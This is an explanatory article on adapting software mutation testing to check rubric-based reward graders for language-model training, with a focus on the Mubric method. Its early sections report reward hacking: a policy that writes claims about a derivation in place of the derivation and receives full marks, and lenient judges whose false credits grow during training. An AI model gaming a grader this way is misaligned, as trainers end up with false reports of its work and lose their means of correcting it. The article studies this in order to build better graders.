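# Mutation testing from software engineering as a model for validating reward graders

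## What is mutation testing, and how does it map onto a grader?

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. An engineer makes many copies of a working program, puts one small fault in each, runs the tests on every copy and counts how many of the faults the tests catch. The method dates from the 1970s. In 2026 several research groups applied it to a different kind of test, the automatic graders that score what language models write. Some of those graders' scores are also used as the reward for training a model, so the model can learn faults that the grader misses.

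### Graders that serve as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be anything that turns a response into a score, such as a few lines of code that compare two numbers for a maths problem with a known answer, or a test suite for a programming problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that open questions in medicine or science allow no such check, because a good answer has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe all at once.

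The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) computes the score by dividing the total weight of the criteria met by the sum of the positive weights. With criteria worth 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the ones worth 5 and 2 scores 0.7. Rubrics can also include criteria with negative weights for particular mistakes. If the same response also makes a mistake worth −4, its score drops to 0.3.

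*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a check against a known answer, or a run of test cases, as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion of weight 1. Researchers also use rubrics where an exact check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes maths rubrics that penalise bad reasoning steps that a final-answer check would miss.

A lenient judge can give a high score to a response that only claims to meet the rubric. Wang and colleagues trained a policy first to imitate answers that a stronger model had written with the rubric in view, and then with reinforcement learning on rubric scores. One prompt, from statistical physics, asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution under a minimum-separation constraint. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy described a derivation instead of giving one. It wrote that its response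 included a combinatorial count, a partition function and a final result, ran to at least 7,000 words, and met the rubric criteria. The judge scored this response 1.000. Another policy, with a different first stage, wrote out the partition function and the restriction on it, and scored 0.648.

That response was typical of the policy. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses at that stage for this kind of talk. When Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses and told it to give no credit for mere claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other policy's average barely changed (0.894 to 0.889).

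Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the physics prompt, seven of them honest attempts that score about 0.65 and one a bluff that scores 1.0. The update then reinforces the bluff, and the next batch contains more bluffs. A grader that is too strict mostly wastes good responses, whereas a lenient one trains the policy to produce more bad ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this drift. They trained a policy on medical questions using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had a panel of three stronger models grade the same responses. At each checkpoint, they identified the criteria that the judge had newly credited and checked how many of those credits the whole panel rejected. Weighted by the rubric, that share rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing, so anyone watching only the reward curve would have thought training was going well. Graders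 therefore need to be tested too, and software engineers have spent decades developing ways to test their own tests.

### A function, two tests and three mutants

Here is a short Python function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

The function `larger` has two tests, which check that `larger(5, 3)` returns 5 and `larger(4, 4)` returns 4. It passes both, and together they run every line of its code, which many teams would take as a sign of thorough testing.

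An engineer mutates the function using mutation operators, which are reusable rules that each introduce one kind of fault. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, lists operators for the C language, such as swapping one comparison for another, replacing a variable with a different one, and deleting a statement. Applying an operator to one spot in the program yields a mutant. Three mutants of `larger` are enough to show every possible outcome.

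| Change | `larger(5, 3)` | `larger(4, 4)` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a > b` becomes `a < b` | 3 (wrong) | 4 | Killed |
| `return b` becomes `return a` | 5 | 4 | Survives, because a test is missing |
| `a > b` becomes `a >= b` | 5 | 4 | Survives, because it is equivalent |

The tests kill the mutant with `<`, since `larger(5, 3)` gives the wrong number. The mutant that always returns `a` passes even though it is badly broken, because neither test puts the larger number second. A third test, checking that `larger(2, 7)` gives 7, would kill it. No test can kill the mutant with `>=`, because it chooses a different argument from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then the result is the same. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original despite the change to its code is called equivalent.

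The mutation score leaves equivalent mutants out of the count:

mutation score = killed / (total − equivalent) = 1 / (3 − 1) = 0.5

With the third test in place, the score rises to 2 / (3 − 1) = 1. Offutt and Untch define the score this way in *Mutation 2000*, and the tester's goal is a score of 1. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) instead defines it as the proportion of all mutants killed, without the subtraction. Under that definition, the score for `larger` would be 1/3 before the new test and 2/3 after it, and could never reach 1. So two published mutation scores may not be comparable.

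The two survivors look the same in the test results, so somebody has to work out which one points to a missing test and which is harmless. Jia and Harman explain in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* that no program can do this in every case, because program equivalence is undecidable.

Surviving mutants are often more useful than the score. *Fault-Based Testing* gives the example of a program that converts line endings between Unix, DOS and Macintosh files. Its seven tests kill one of four mutants, a score of 25%, or 33% with the equivalent mutant excluded. One test that could kill a survivor uses a file that mixes DOS and Unix line endings, and that file also broke the original program. One of the book's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

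### Where the idea came from

Planting faults on purpose is older than mutation testing. Around 1970, Gerald Weinberg's book *The Psychology of Computer Programming* proposed adding known bugs to a program, both to train programmers and to estimate how well they find unknown ones. Weinberg called this "bebugging", though "fault seeding" is the more common term. The idea came from air-defence radar rooms, where artificial aircraft on the screens kept operators alert and gave a measure of their performance.

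Harlan Mills at IBM soon developed the idea into a statistical method. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) gives the basic measure, the number of seeded faults found so far divided by the number planted. If testers find 80 of 100 seeded faults along with 40 real ones, they can estimate that they have found 80% of the real faults and that about ten remain. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the seeded faults resemble real ones, a concern that also applies to mutation testing.

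Offutt and Untch trace mutation testing itself to a term paper Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. *Hints on Test Data Selection*, by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, launched the field in 1978. Mutation testing uses rules to make many versions of a program, each with one fault, and measures how well the tests detect the faults, whereas Weinberg's scheme hid faults in a program and measured how well people found them.

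Real bugs can be large and tangled, and mutants are tiny, so the method needs some reason to expect that mutants will represent them. It rests on two assumptions:

- The competent programmer hypothesis is the claim that real programs are close to correct; in the version of Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, either the program is right or some program near it is.
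- The coupling hypothesis is the claim that tests which catch all simple faults also catch most complex ones.

*Fault-Based Testing* acknowledges that accepting both in full takes a "leap of faith". It adds that the method can be useful to people who don't make that leap, as long as they remember that their conclusions depend on the quality of the planted faults.

### From programs to responses

In *Mubric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explicitly compare a rubric's role to that of a test suite, with the response as the thing being tested. You can test a grader by introducing one flaw into a good response to a task (the reference response) and checking whether the score falls. The other mutation testing terms correspond as follows.

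| Software testing | Grading responses |
|---|---|
| Program under test | Reference response |
| Specification | Requirements of the task |
| Test suite | Grader: the rubric together with the judge that applies it |
| Single test | Single criterion |
| Fault | Flaw |
| Mutation operator, such as "swap one comparison for another" | Mutation operator, such as "keep the final answer but break one reasoning step" |
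| Mutant | Mutated response |
| A test fails, which kills the mutant | The score falls, which kills the mutated response |
| Surviving mutant, a sign of a missing test | Surviving mutated response, a sign of a missing or badly worded criterion |
| Equivalent mutant | Edit that leaves the quality of the response unchanged |

An example from Yang and colleagues runs closely parallel to the missing test for `larger`. The task is a request for a tahini recipe. The reference response tells the cook not to brown the sesame seeds too much, because burnt seeds can taste bitter. The mutated response says instead that toasting fully removes the seeds' natural oils and so prevents bitterness, which is false. Everything else stays the same. Under the initial rubric of seven criteria both versions score 100. The criteria cover the ingredients and the order of the steps, and the false sentence violates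 none of them. After a revision that added a criterion on factual accuracy, the reference response still scores 100 and the mutated one 87.5. (The revision also tightened a criterion on quantities, and a small part of the drop comes from there.)

But a rubric needs a judge to apply it, which makes a surviving mutant harder to interpret than in software. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, the task is to estimate how many words people speak on Earth in a day. The reference response multiplies 130 words a minute by 60 to get 7,800 an hour. The mutated response gets 78,000 from the same multiplication but still arrives at the original final estimate. This time the initial rubric did have a relevant criterion, which ruled out major calculation errors and contradictions. The judge still gave the mutated response full marks on that criterion, both initially and in three extra scoring runs.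 The score dropped to 82.35 only when the criterion explicitly required intermediate calculations to be correct.

The fault was probably partly in the rubric and partly in the judge. A stronger judge might have caught the error under the old wording, and this judge caught it under the new wording. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that a rubric is written in natural language, and that its wording and format can change the scores. It therefore makes sense to report a mutation result for a particular rubric and judge together, not for the rubric alone.

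### Where the match is loose

Mutation testing maps onto a grader closely enough to be useful, but the mapping is inexact for the scores, the meaning of quality, and the author of the response.

A test of `larger` passes or fails, and it will do the same tomorrow. A judge returns a number, and a second reading of the same response may produce a different one. If the reference response gets 92 and the mutated one 90, has the grader caught the flaw, or did the judge just read a little differently the second time? Yang and colleagues deal with this by requiring a minimum drop, and by rescoring apparent survivors three times and taking the majority result. Where to set the minimum is a choice that the tester of `larger` never faces. (Software has some graded checkers of its own; *Measuring the Checker* (2026) adapts mutation analysis to numerical ones, for code that runs on graphics processors.)

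Response quality also lacks the exact definition that program equivalence has. Two versions of `larger` are equivalent if they return the same number for every pair of inputs, and this definition holds even for programs whose equivalence may be impossible to decide. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) worked with domain class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a piece of software and the relations between them. Given a description of patients who book appointments with doctors, one designer may include a receptionist and another may fold that role into a general idea of booking, and which diagram is better depends on its purpose.

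Trained annotators often disagree about whether a criticism is valid. Delcourt and colleagues collected 428 criticisms that language-model judges had made of unaltered diagrams, and had two trained annotators label each one valid, invalid or uncertain. The annotators gave the same label to 65% of them. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.32. It will sometimes be just as debatable whether a planted "flaw" is really a flaw.

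The analogy is loosest in who writes the work being tested, and this difference matters most for training. The competent programmer hypothesis relies on programmers generally wanting their programs to work, but reinforcement learning moves a policy toward whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not it is good. A grader may wrongly accept a kind of response that no human writer would think to submit, and training can reveal this error even if ordinary use never would. Such an error is an exploitable false positive, meaning a wrong acceptance that the policy can learn to trigger.

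The physics response that scored 1.000 is an example. A typical mutation operator would break one step in a good derivation, but this response contains hardly any derivation at all. A grader could conceivably kill every mutated response made from good derivations and still give this one full marks, unless someone had written an operator that replaces content with claims about content.

### What it adds to agreement with experts

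The standard way to validate a judge is to collect responses, have people label them, and see how often the judge agrees. This works, but the labels are expensive. A low alpha, like the one for the class diagrams, means the labelers disagree with each other, so the judge has no consistent standard to match. An ordinary sample of responses may also contain few examples of the flaw someone is worried about.

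The edit that creates a mutated response also provides its label. When one of Delcourt and colleagues' operators deletes the class Library from a diagram, it also produces the sentence "the class Library is missing". The flaw is "known by construction", so nobody has to inspect the result to find it. The judge then lists the problems it finds, and the mutant counts as killed if one of them matches the sentence closely enough. Delcourt and colleagues' hand evaluation covered 60 judgments on ten diagrams, while the mutation run covered 3,282 judgments on 547 mutants. Trying another judge or prompt would have required another run but no new annotation.

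Practice falls somewhat short of this principle. They labelled 209 judgments by hand to decide how close a match had to be. Their operators also encode a view of what a good class diagram looks like, so the test still depends on some expert opinion, but people state that opinion once, in a rule, instead of applying it afresh to every response.

On the evidence so far, mutation testing ranks judges roughly as experts do. Delcourt and colleagues compared six judge configurations, a very small sample, and the mutation results ordered 11 of the 15 possible pairs the same way as the hand evaluation did. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) tested 11 judge models with automatically generated changes whose effect on the score is known in advance. Its ranking on faithfulness was close to that of a human-labelled benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.852. A rival testing harness reached only 0.100 on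 the same comparison, so knowing a change's effect on the score isn't enough to make a test informative, and the choice of changes matters a lot.

In the class-diagram experiment, the two methods disagreed about gpt-5-mini, one of the judge models. It caught 86.6% of the planted defects, almost as many as the best model, but in the hand evaluation only 35.5% of its complaints about unaltered diagrams were valid. A judge that complains about everything will eventually flag the planted defect, so it scores well when only kills are counted. Delcourt and colleagues therefore still use manual evaluation to check for false positives.

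## How is a rubric grader tested with mutated responses, step by step?

The tahini recipe with the false claim about sesame oil comes from Mubric, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026. Mubric uses mutation testing to repair a rubric as well as to measure it. When a planted flaw doesn't lower a response's score, a language model rewrites the rubric and the judge scores the responses again. Mubric builds its library of mutation operators once, then tests a rubric for every new task.

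### Collecting the flaws

Mubric takes its mutation operators from mistakes that models have already made, because prose has no grammar from which to derive them. In C, the grammar allows one comparison to be replaced with another, so the operators follow from the language itself. Mubric starts with 1,000 pairs of responses, each containing a preferred and a dispreferred answer to the same prompt. A language model identifies what is wrong with the worse answer and describes the flaw without the topic-specific details, so that the same flaw can be added to a response about something else. This produced 201 operators.

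Each operator has four parts: a transformation type (how the response changes), a quality aspect (what the edit makes worse), a condition for when the operator applies, and an instruction for making the edit. The operator that produced the tahini mutant has the type "fabricate" and the aspect "factuality", and its instruction is to replace a correct factual statement with a false claim. The condition limits an operator to tasks it suits, so one that breaks function calls isn't applied to a recipe.

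Recording both an operator's type and the aspect it harms is useful because different types can harm the same aspect. Of the 43 operators that harm logical correctness, 17 break the reasoning directly, 9 fabricate something and 8 leave something out. Factuality has 31 operators but conciseness has only 5, so few mutants could expose a rubric that lets padding through.

The pairs come from a public collection, and a human didn't always choose the preferred answer. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assembled the collection from existing datasets. For science and medical prompts, the researchers generated answers with open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and ranked them using two reward models (models trained to predict preferences). For one set of instruction-following prompts, the preferred answer was one that passed every automatic check. Operators mined from such pairs may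 therefore reflect what reward models score highly and the mistakes that fairly small language models make.

### Running the test

For a new task, a language model first writes an initial rubric from the task description. The test then goes as follows:

1. Select the operators that fit the task.
2. Apply each one separately to the reference response, so that every mutated response has one planted flaw.
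3. Check that the edit really made the response worse.
4. Have the judge score the reference response and the mutated one under the rubric.
5. If the penalty is too small, pass the flaw to a language model that revises the rubric.
6. Score both responses again under the revised rubric.

The operators selected in step 1 vary a lot by subject. In coding tasks, 70% of them target logical correctness. In science and maths tasks, the most common target is factuality, at 43%. In tasks that test instruction following, most of the operators make the response misinterpret the request or leave part of it out.

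The judge gives each criterion a score from 0 to 4, and the total is a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 100:

total = 100 × (sum of weight × criterion score) / (4 × sum of weights)

In one of Mubric's coding tasks, the user wants a form in Django, a Python web framework, that takes a job title and a city and prints them on a result page. The mutated response changes one file name, so submitting the form brings back the empty form. The initial rubric has a criterion about passing the inputs to a result page, but the judge gives both the original and mutated responses 100. After the revision model rewrites that criterion to specify what should happen on submission, the judge gives the mutated response 2 out of 4 on it. The criterion has weight 3 and the rubric's weights sum to 13, so the mutated response's total falls by 100 × (3 × 2) / (4 × 13) = 11.54 points, to 88.46.

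Mubric counts a flaw as detected if the total drops by at least 8 points or if any single criterion drops by at least 2. The second condition catches local failures that averaging dilutes. In the Django rubric, a drop from 4 to 0 on a criterion of weight 1 would lower the total by only 7.7 points, so the 8-point test alone would miss a complete failure on that criterion.

The three extra scoring runs for each apparent miss protect against needless revisions. They don't help when the judge happens to mark the mutated response down for an unrelated reason, which hides a gap in the rubric.

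The exact thresholds seem to matter little. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried seven combinations on 129 chat tasks, with the total threshold anywhere from 4 to 16 points and the criterion threshold from 1 to 4. Six of them led to the same final accuracy, and the strictest got one more task wrong. A likely reason is that survivors tend to leave no trace in the score at all: in all three of the worked examples that they published, the initial gap between the two versions was exactly zero. (Other detection rules make more difference, especially for judges that complain about everything.)

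### The tahini recipe again

The false claim about sesame oil survived at first because it broke none of the initial criteria. The revision added a factual-accuracy criterion with weight 2 that covers ingredients, methods and culinary properties. On this criterion, the reference recipe scored 4 out of 4 and the mutated one scored 1. The mutated recipe's total fell from 100 to 87.5, so the flaw now met both conditions for detection.

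Other mutants of the same recipe had also survived, and the revision model used them to tighten two existing criteria, one on quantities and one on staying on task. The judge took a point off the mutated recipe under the new wording on quantities, although the planted flaw had nothing to do with quantities. Because one revision addresses several mutants at once, it is hard to attribute a better score to any particular change.

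### Does the revised rubric pick better answers?

A rubric that kills its mutants still has to tell better responses from worse ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 703 tasks, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, by checking how often the rubric's scores favoured the preferred one. They ran the test once with GPT-5.4-mini and once with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, using the same model within each run to write the rubrics and judge the responses. Mubric's accuracy over both runs was 57.27%, compared with 49.78% for the best of six other methods for generating rubrics.

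That runner-up is multi-role rubric generation (MRRG), from *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It also tries to find criteria that a single attempt would miss, but it does so by having a language model write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist). MRRG then pools the results and deletes exact duplicates, but it never checks the rubric against a flawed response.

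| Tasks | MRRG, GPT-5.4-mini | Mubric, GPT-5.4-mini | MRRG, Gemini | Mubric, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and maths | 62.9% | 60.4% | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| Code | 58.7% | 63.0% | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| Instruction following | 60.5% | 66.1% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Chat (RubricBench) | 58.0% | 62.7% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 31.0% | 62.8% | 26.4% | 42.6% |

Mubric comes first in eight of the ten settings, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe its gains as broadly consistent across domains. The gains are consistent in direction but very uneven in size. Mubric leads MRRG by 32 points with one model and 16 with the other on the chat tasks from RM-Bench, but by an average of only about 3.5 points over the remaining eight settings. The 129 chat tasks make up less than a fifth of the set but account for more than half of the overall gain.

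A plausible reason is that Mubric's mutants resemble the errors that separate the two responses in *RM-Bench* (2024), since more than half of the operators Mubric selected for these tasks target factuality. *RM-Bench* focuses on subtle differences between responses and on the influence of style, which lowers even state-of-the-art reward models to about chance accuracy. Mutation testing may help most when fluent writing makes a small factual mistake hard to notice, and much less elsewhere.

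The significance results deserve some caution. Mubric's lead over the best baseline is reported as significant in seven of the eight settings where it came first, but in several of those its lead over MRRG is only about seven tasks. The test used, McNemar's, counts only tasks where one method is right and the other wrong. A lead of seven is significant at the 5% level only if there are at most nine such tasks, which would be remarkably few for rubrics that two methods generated independently.

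The 57% accuracy is also only slightly above the 50% that guessing would get on a choice between two responses, partly because the tasks are meant to be hard. The other 574 tasks come from RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) picked from older benchmarks for their difficulty. In many pairs, the worse response is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, has nicer formatting or sounds more confident. Without a rubric, the judge models they tested favoured the better response between 39% and 57% of the time.

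But the difficulty of the tasks is only part of the explanation, because people can write rubrics that work on them. Zhang and colleagues found that seven judge models were 73% to 85% accurate with rubrics written by human experts, and 47% to 60% accurate with rubrics the models had written themselves. Mubric's results on its share of these tasks range from 50% to 66%. The comparison is rough because the judges and the selection of tasks differ, but most of the accuracy gap between model-written and human-written rubrics seems to remain.

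Mubric's evaluation also leaves out RubricBench's safety tasks, an omission that matters for training rewards. Self-written rubrics did worst on safety, where most of the self-written methods scored between 25% and 39%. Human rubrics brought accuracy there to around 90%, mainly by stating when the right answer is a refusal. A natural test would be to plant a flaw such as "comply with a request that should be refused".

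### What the mutants contribute

Mubric could beat other methods for reasons unrelated to mutants, such as a better prompt for the initial rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore removed parts of the procedure, using only Gemini-2.5-flash-lite to save money.

| Version | Accuracy | Correct out of 703 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Mubric | 51.78% | 364 |
| Initial rubric, never revised | 47.94% | 337 |
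| Revised without any mutants | 45.38% | 319 |
| Revised with operators invented for each task | 44.24% | 311 |

The loop improved the initial rubric by 27 tasks, or 3.84 points. This is the best single estimate of what mutation testing adds here, and it is much smaller than the headline gap of 7.48. With Gemini, MRRG got 319 tasks right, 18 fewer than Mubric's initial rubric got before mutation testing.

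Asking a model to improve a rubric without evidence of what was wrong made the rubric worse. Mubric uses GPT-5.4, a stronger model than either judge, for its auxiliary steps, and the rival methods had no such help. But a stronger editor can't explain the gain by itself, because the version without mutants used the same revision model as full Mubric and still did worse than the original rubric. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when models repeatedly refined their own rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's hardly changed.

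The version in the last row plants flaws and revises the rubric in response, as full Mubric does, but a model makes up the operators for each task instead of choosing them from the library. Surprisingly, it did worse than leaving the rubric alone in every domain. This suggests that the loop depends on good mutants and that bad ones make the rubric worse, presumably because each surviving mutant prompts a new demand whether or not its flaw was worth catching.

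Invented flaws did help in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which built a comparable loop with no library of operators. In one step, a model writes bad responses that the current rubric might overlook. A second model, which sees only the task and one response, lists concrete defects, and a third turns the ones that the rubric doesn't cover into criteria. *Rubricon* measured the correlation between how a generated rubric and an expert's rubric rank the same responses, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the first round of refinement, this step raised the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, more than any other step did. Two things may explain the difference from Mubric's result. The model that looks for defects never sees the rubric, so the rubric can't influence which defects it lists, and a later step removes criteria that perform badly.

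### Fitting a rubric to its own mutants

Mubric retests a revised rubric on the mutants that prompted the revision. Passing that retest is weak evidence that the rubric will catch other errors, because the revision may be tailored to those mutants. For example, the revised Django criterion explicitly rules out sending the user back to the form, which nearly describes the planted bug, yet the judge still gave the broken code half marks. The tahini criterion is much broader and would catch false claims about cooking that no mutant contained.

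Adding a test for a surviving mutant is less risky in software than adding a criterion to a rubric. Every correct version of the function, however it is written, passes the test that `larger(2, 7)` returns 7. But the reference response is the only one sure to meet a new criterion. Other good responses may fail it, in which case the rubric favors answers that resemble the reference.

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) describes how an edited response can make an unnecessary criterion look useful. Its example is a multiple-choice question that asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is "check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps". To test the criterion, a model writes a response that satisfies it by factoring 21 and 27 and then showing that 29 is prime. The model then edits the response to violate the criterion, removing both steps and leaving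 only "Answer: (C)". A judge prefers the full version, so the criterion seems to matter. But a response that explains in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3 would also be good, and it would fail the criterion.

The edit removed the justification along with the two-step format. Mubric could have the reverse problem. If an operator deletes a worked explanation, the response gets worse, so the mutant is valid. But a rubric revised to require an explanation in that particular form would penalise good answers that take a different approach.

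Their remedy is to add a second comparison. A model writes the best response it can that violates the criterion from scratch, then edits it to comply. If the edit doesn't improve the response, the criterion is dropped. For the prime number question, splitting the one-step answer in two doesn't improve it. Yang, Pan and colleagues measured the effect on nine sets of response pairs. Rubrics built with only the first comparison picked the better response 76.11% of the time, and those built with both picked it 79.24% of the time. Mubric could adopt this by running each new criterion against a few good responses that differ from the reference.

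Pruning criteria is another safeguard, though none of Mubric's three worked examples deletes one. Tkachenko and colleagues collect sample responses from a stronger and a weaker model. For each criterion, they subtract the share of the weaker model's responses that pass from the share of the stronger model's that pass. They drop the criterion if the difference is below −0.10 or if a language model judges that an evasive or weak response could satisfy it. In the first round, additions expanded the average rubric from 20.6 criteria to 31.0. Pruning cut it to 26.7 and improved its agreement with expert rubrics from 0.395 to 0.408. The method assumes that the stronger model usually gives the better answer, which will be wrong for some tasks.

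They also assessed the finished rubrics on responses from eight models that weren't used to build them, some newer than the model that wrote the rubrics. Mubric's accuracy on 703 tasks is a similar check, since it depends on ranking pairs of responses and not on killing mutants. That accuracy doesn't measure how much of the improvement on the mutants themselves was overfitting. To measure this, one could hold back a third of the operators during revision and test whether the final rubric catches their flaws as well as it catches the others.

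### Language models in nearly every role

In Mubric, language models find the flaws, write the operators, edit the responses, check the edits, write the rubric, revise it and judge the result. If they all miss some kind of flaw, no operator for it enters the library. If one does get in, the check in step 3 may still reject the mutant as no worse than the original, and the loop would then report no problems with the rubric.

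Using models from several companies would help less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often judge models are wrong on the same items. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right response in over 90% of 400 pairs, but all three got the same pair wrong 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors were about as strongly correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

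Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The error correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Six frontier judges, with an average correlation of 0.44, are equivalent to 1.88 independent ones. Adding five open-weight judges raises that to 3.83. These figures describe judges choosing between two responses. Nobody has measured whether a model that plants flaws overlooks the same kinds of flaws as the model that grades the responses, but it seems likely. Having people inspect a sample of the responses that the loop passes would be an easy precaution.

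Mubric also lacks the most important test of a reward, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on its rubrics. Its rivals have been tested this way. Fu and colleagues used MRRG's scores to train a 3-billion-parameter model, which beat the best policy trained on single-role rubrics by 1.7 points on a general benchmark and by 3.4 on a hard medical one. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on medical questions, and it scored 4.5% higher under physicians' criteria than the same model trained on rubrics from the strongest competing generator.

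Yang, Pan and colleagues trained three policies on rubrics from five methods, and rubrics that ranked responses better usually, but not always, produced better policies. Their own rubrics were 3.2 points more accurate at picking the better response than the runner-up's, but on one of three benchmarks the runner-up's rubrics produced a marginally better 7-billion-parameter policy. Mubric's lead over MRRG was measured on pairs of responses that existed before its rubrics did. A policy in training would write new responses while being trained to raise its rubric score.

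## What if an altered response is no worse than the original?

Mubric checks each edited response before scoring it, because an edit meant to make a response worse sometimes doesn't. In that case, a judge that gives both versions the same score is right, and counting this as a miss would make the judge look worse than it is. Software testers have struggled for decades with the same problem in the form of equivalent mutants, such as the copy of `larger` with `>=`.

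### Why no tool finds every equivalent mutant

*Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) notes that program equivalence is undecidable in general. For example, a program might run another program P and then return 0, while its mutant runs P and then returns 1. If P finishes, the two return different numbers, but if P runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. A tool that could recognise every equivalent mutant could therefore tell whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can do this.

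Many individual cases are still easy, as with `larger`. In the hard cases, a mutant that no test has killed may be equivalent, or it may be what *Cerebro* (2021) calls "stubborn", meaning that some test would kill it but nobody has found that test. Asking a person doesn't settle which it is, because people misjudge equivalence about 20% of the time.

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent, and *Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives a range of 10% to 40%. A tester mostly cares about the share of equivalent mutants among the survivors, which depends on how good the tests are. Suppose 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent. If a weak test suite kills 45 mutants, 10 of the 55 survivors (18%) are equivalent. If a strong one kills 85, 10 of the 15 survivors (67%) are equivalent. As the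 tests improve, a larger share of the effort spent examining survivors is wasted.

In *LLMorpheus* (2024), two people classified by hand up to 50 surviving mutants from each of several projects. Of the 430 sampled survivors from StrykerJS, a conventional rule-based tool, 395 (92%) were not equivalent to the original code, which means the tests had missed something. Another 5 were equivalent, and 30 were unclear. Among the survivors written by a language model, 78% were not equivalent.

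### Partial remedies

One remedy is to compile the original and the mutant with the compiler's optimisations switched on, then check whether the machine code is identical. For example, if the mutant changes `x * 1` to `x / 1` and `x` is a whole number, an optimising compiler reduces both to `x`, so the machine code matches. Identical machine code proves that the two programs are equivalent, but different machine code doesn't prove that they aren't, because the same computation can be written in many ways.

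Shu and colleagues compared this method with trained detectors on Java and C mutants. The compiler-based methods did badly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at most 51% on Java and 10% on C. But Shu and colleagues counted any pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer, so these figures partly reflect mismatched compiler versions.

The best classifiers built on pretrained code models reached an average precision of 96% and an average recall of 76% on Java. These averages give equal weight to equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, which hides a large difference between the two. They correspond to a detector that recognised 128 of 249 equivalent mutants and wrongly discarded none of the 1,401 others. Such a filter is useful even though it misses about half of the equivalent mutants. Models that Shu and colleagues prompted without training them for the task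 did worse, but the newest GPT model they tried dates from 2023, and current ones would probably do better.

Meta has used a prompted detector in production. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system in which a language model plants privacy faults in Kotlin code and then writes tests to catch them. Rule-based tools typically produce 10% to 15% equivalent mutants, but ACH produced a much higher share. Of the 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, 25% were identical to the original code, and in a hand check of 381 mutants, 137 (36%) were equivalent.

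The detector shows a language model both versions of the code and asks whether they always do the same thing. It found 47% of the equivalent mutants (its recall), and 79% of the mutants it labelled equivalent were equivalent (its precision). Many of its errors came from comments, which have no effect on what code does. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model that was supposed to plant a fault had only added a comment, such as "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated". The detector could easily accept such a comment as true. The judge in the physics example made a similar mistake when it gave full marks to claims about a derivation. With added comments stripped out and identical copies removed automatically, recall rose to 96% and precision to 95%. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the mutants being mostly easy to tell apart, rather than to the detector.

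Equivalent mutants only waste computing time in ACH, because engineers don't review mutants, only tests that have already killed one. They are a bigger problem when kills are a reward. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write tests by rewarding it for each newly killed mutant, and the model can never earn that reward from an equivalent mutant because no test can kill it. Simple rules screen out some of these mutants, for example by checking that a changed constant has a new value.

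Equivalent mutants also matter less in a comparison. *Mutation Analysis* makes this point about fuzzers, tools that test programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. No fuzzer can kill an equivalent mutant, so these mutants lower every fuzzer's score equally and don't change the ranking. Unfortunately, this reasoning doesn't hold when testing a judge.

### No exact test for "no worse"

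Two programs are either equivalent or not, even when no one can determine which. But whether one version of a response is worse than another depends on what the task requires, how large a loss must be to count, and who is judging.

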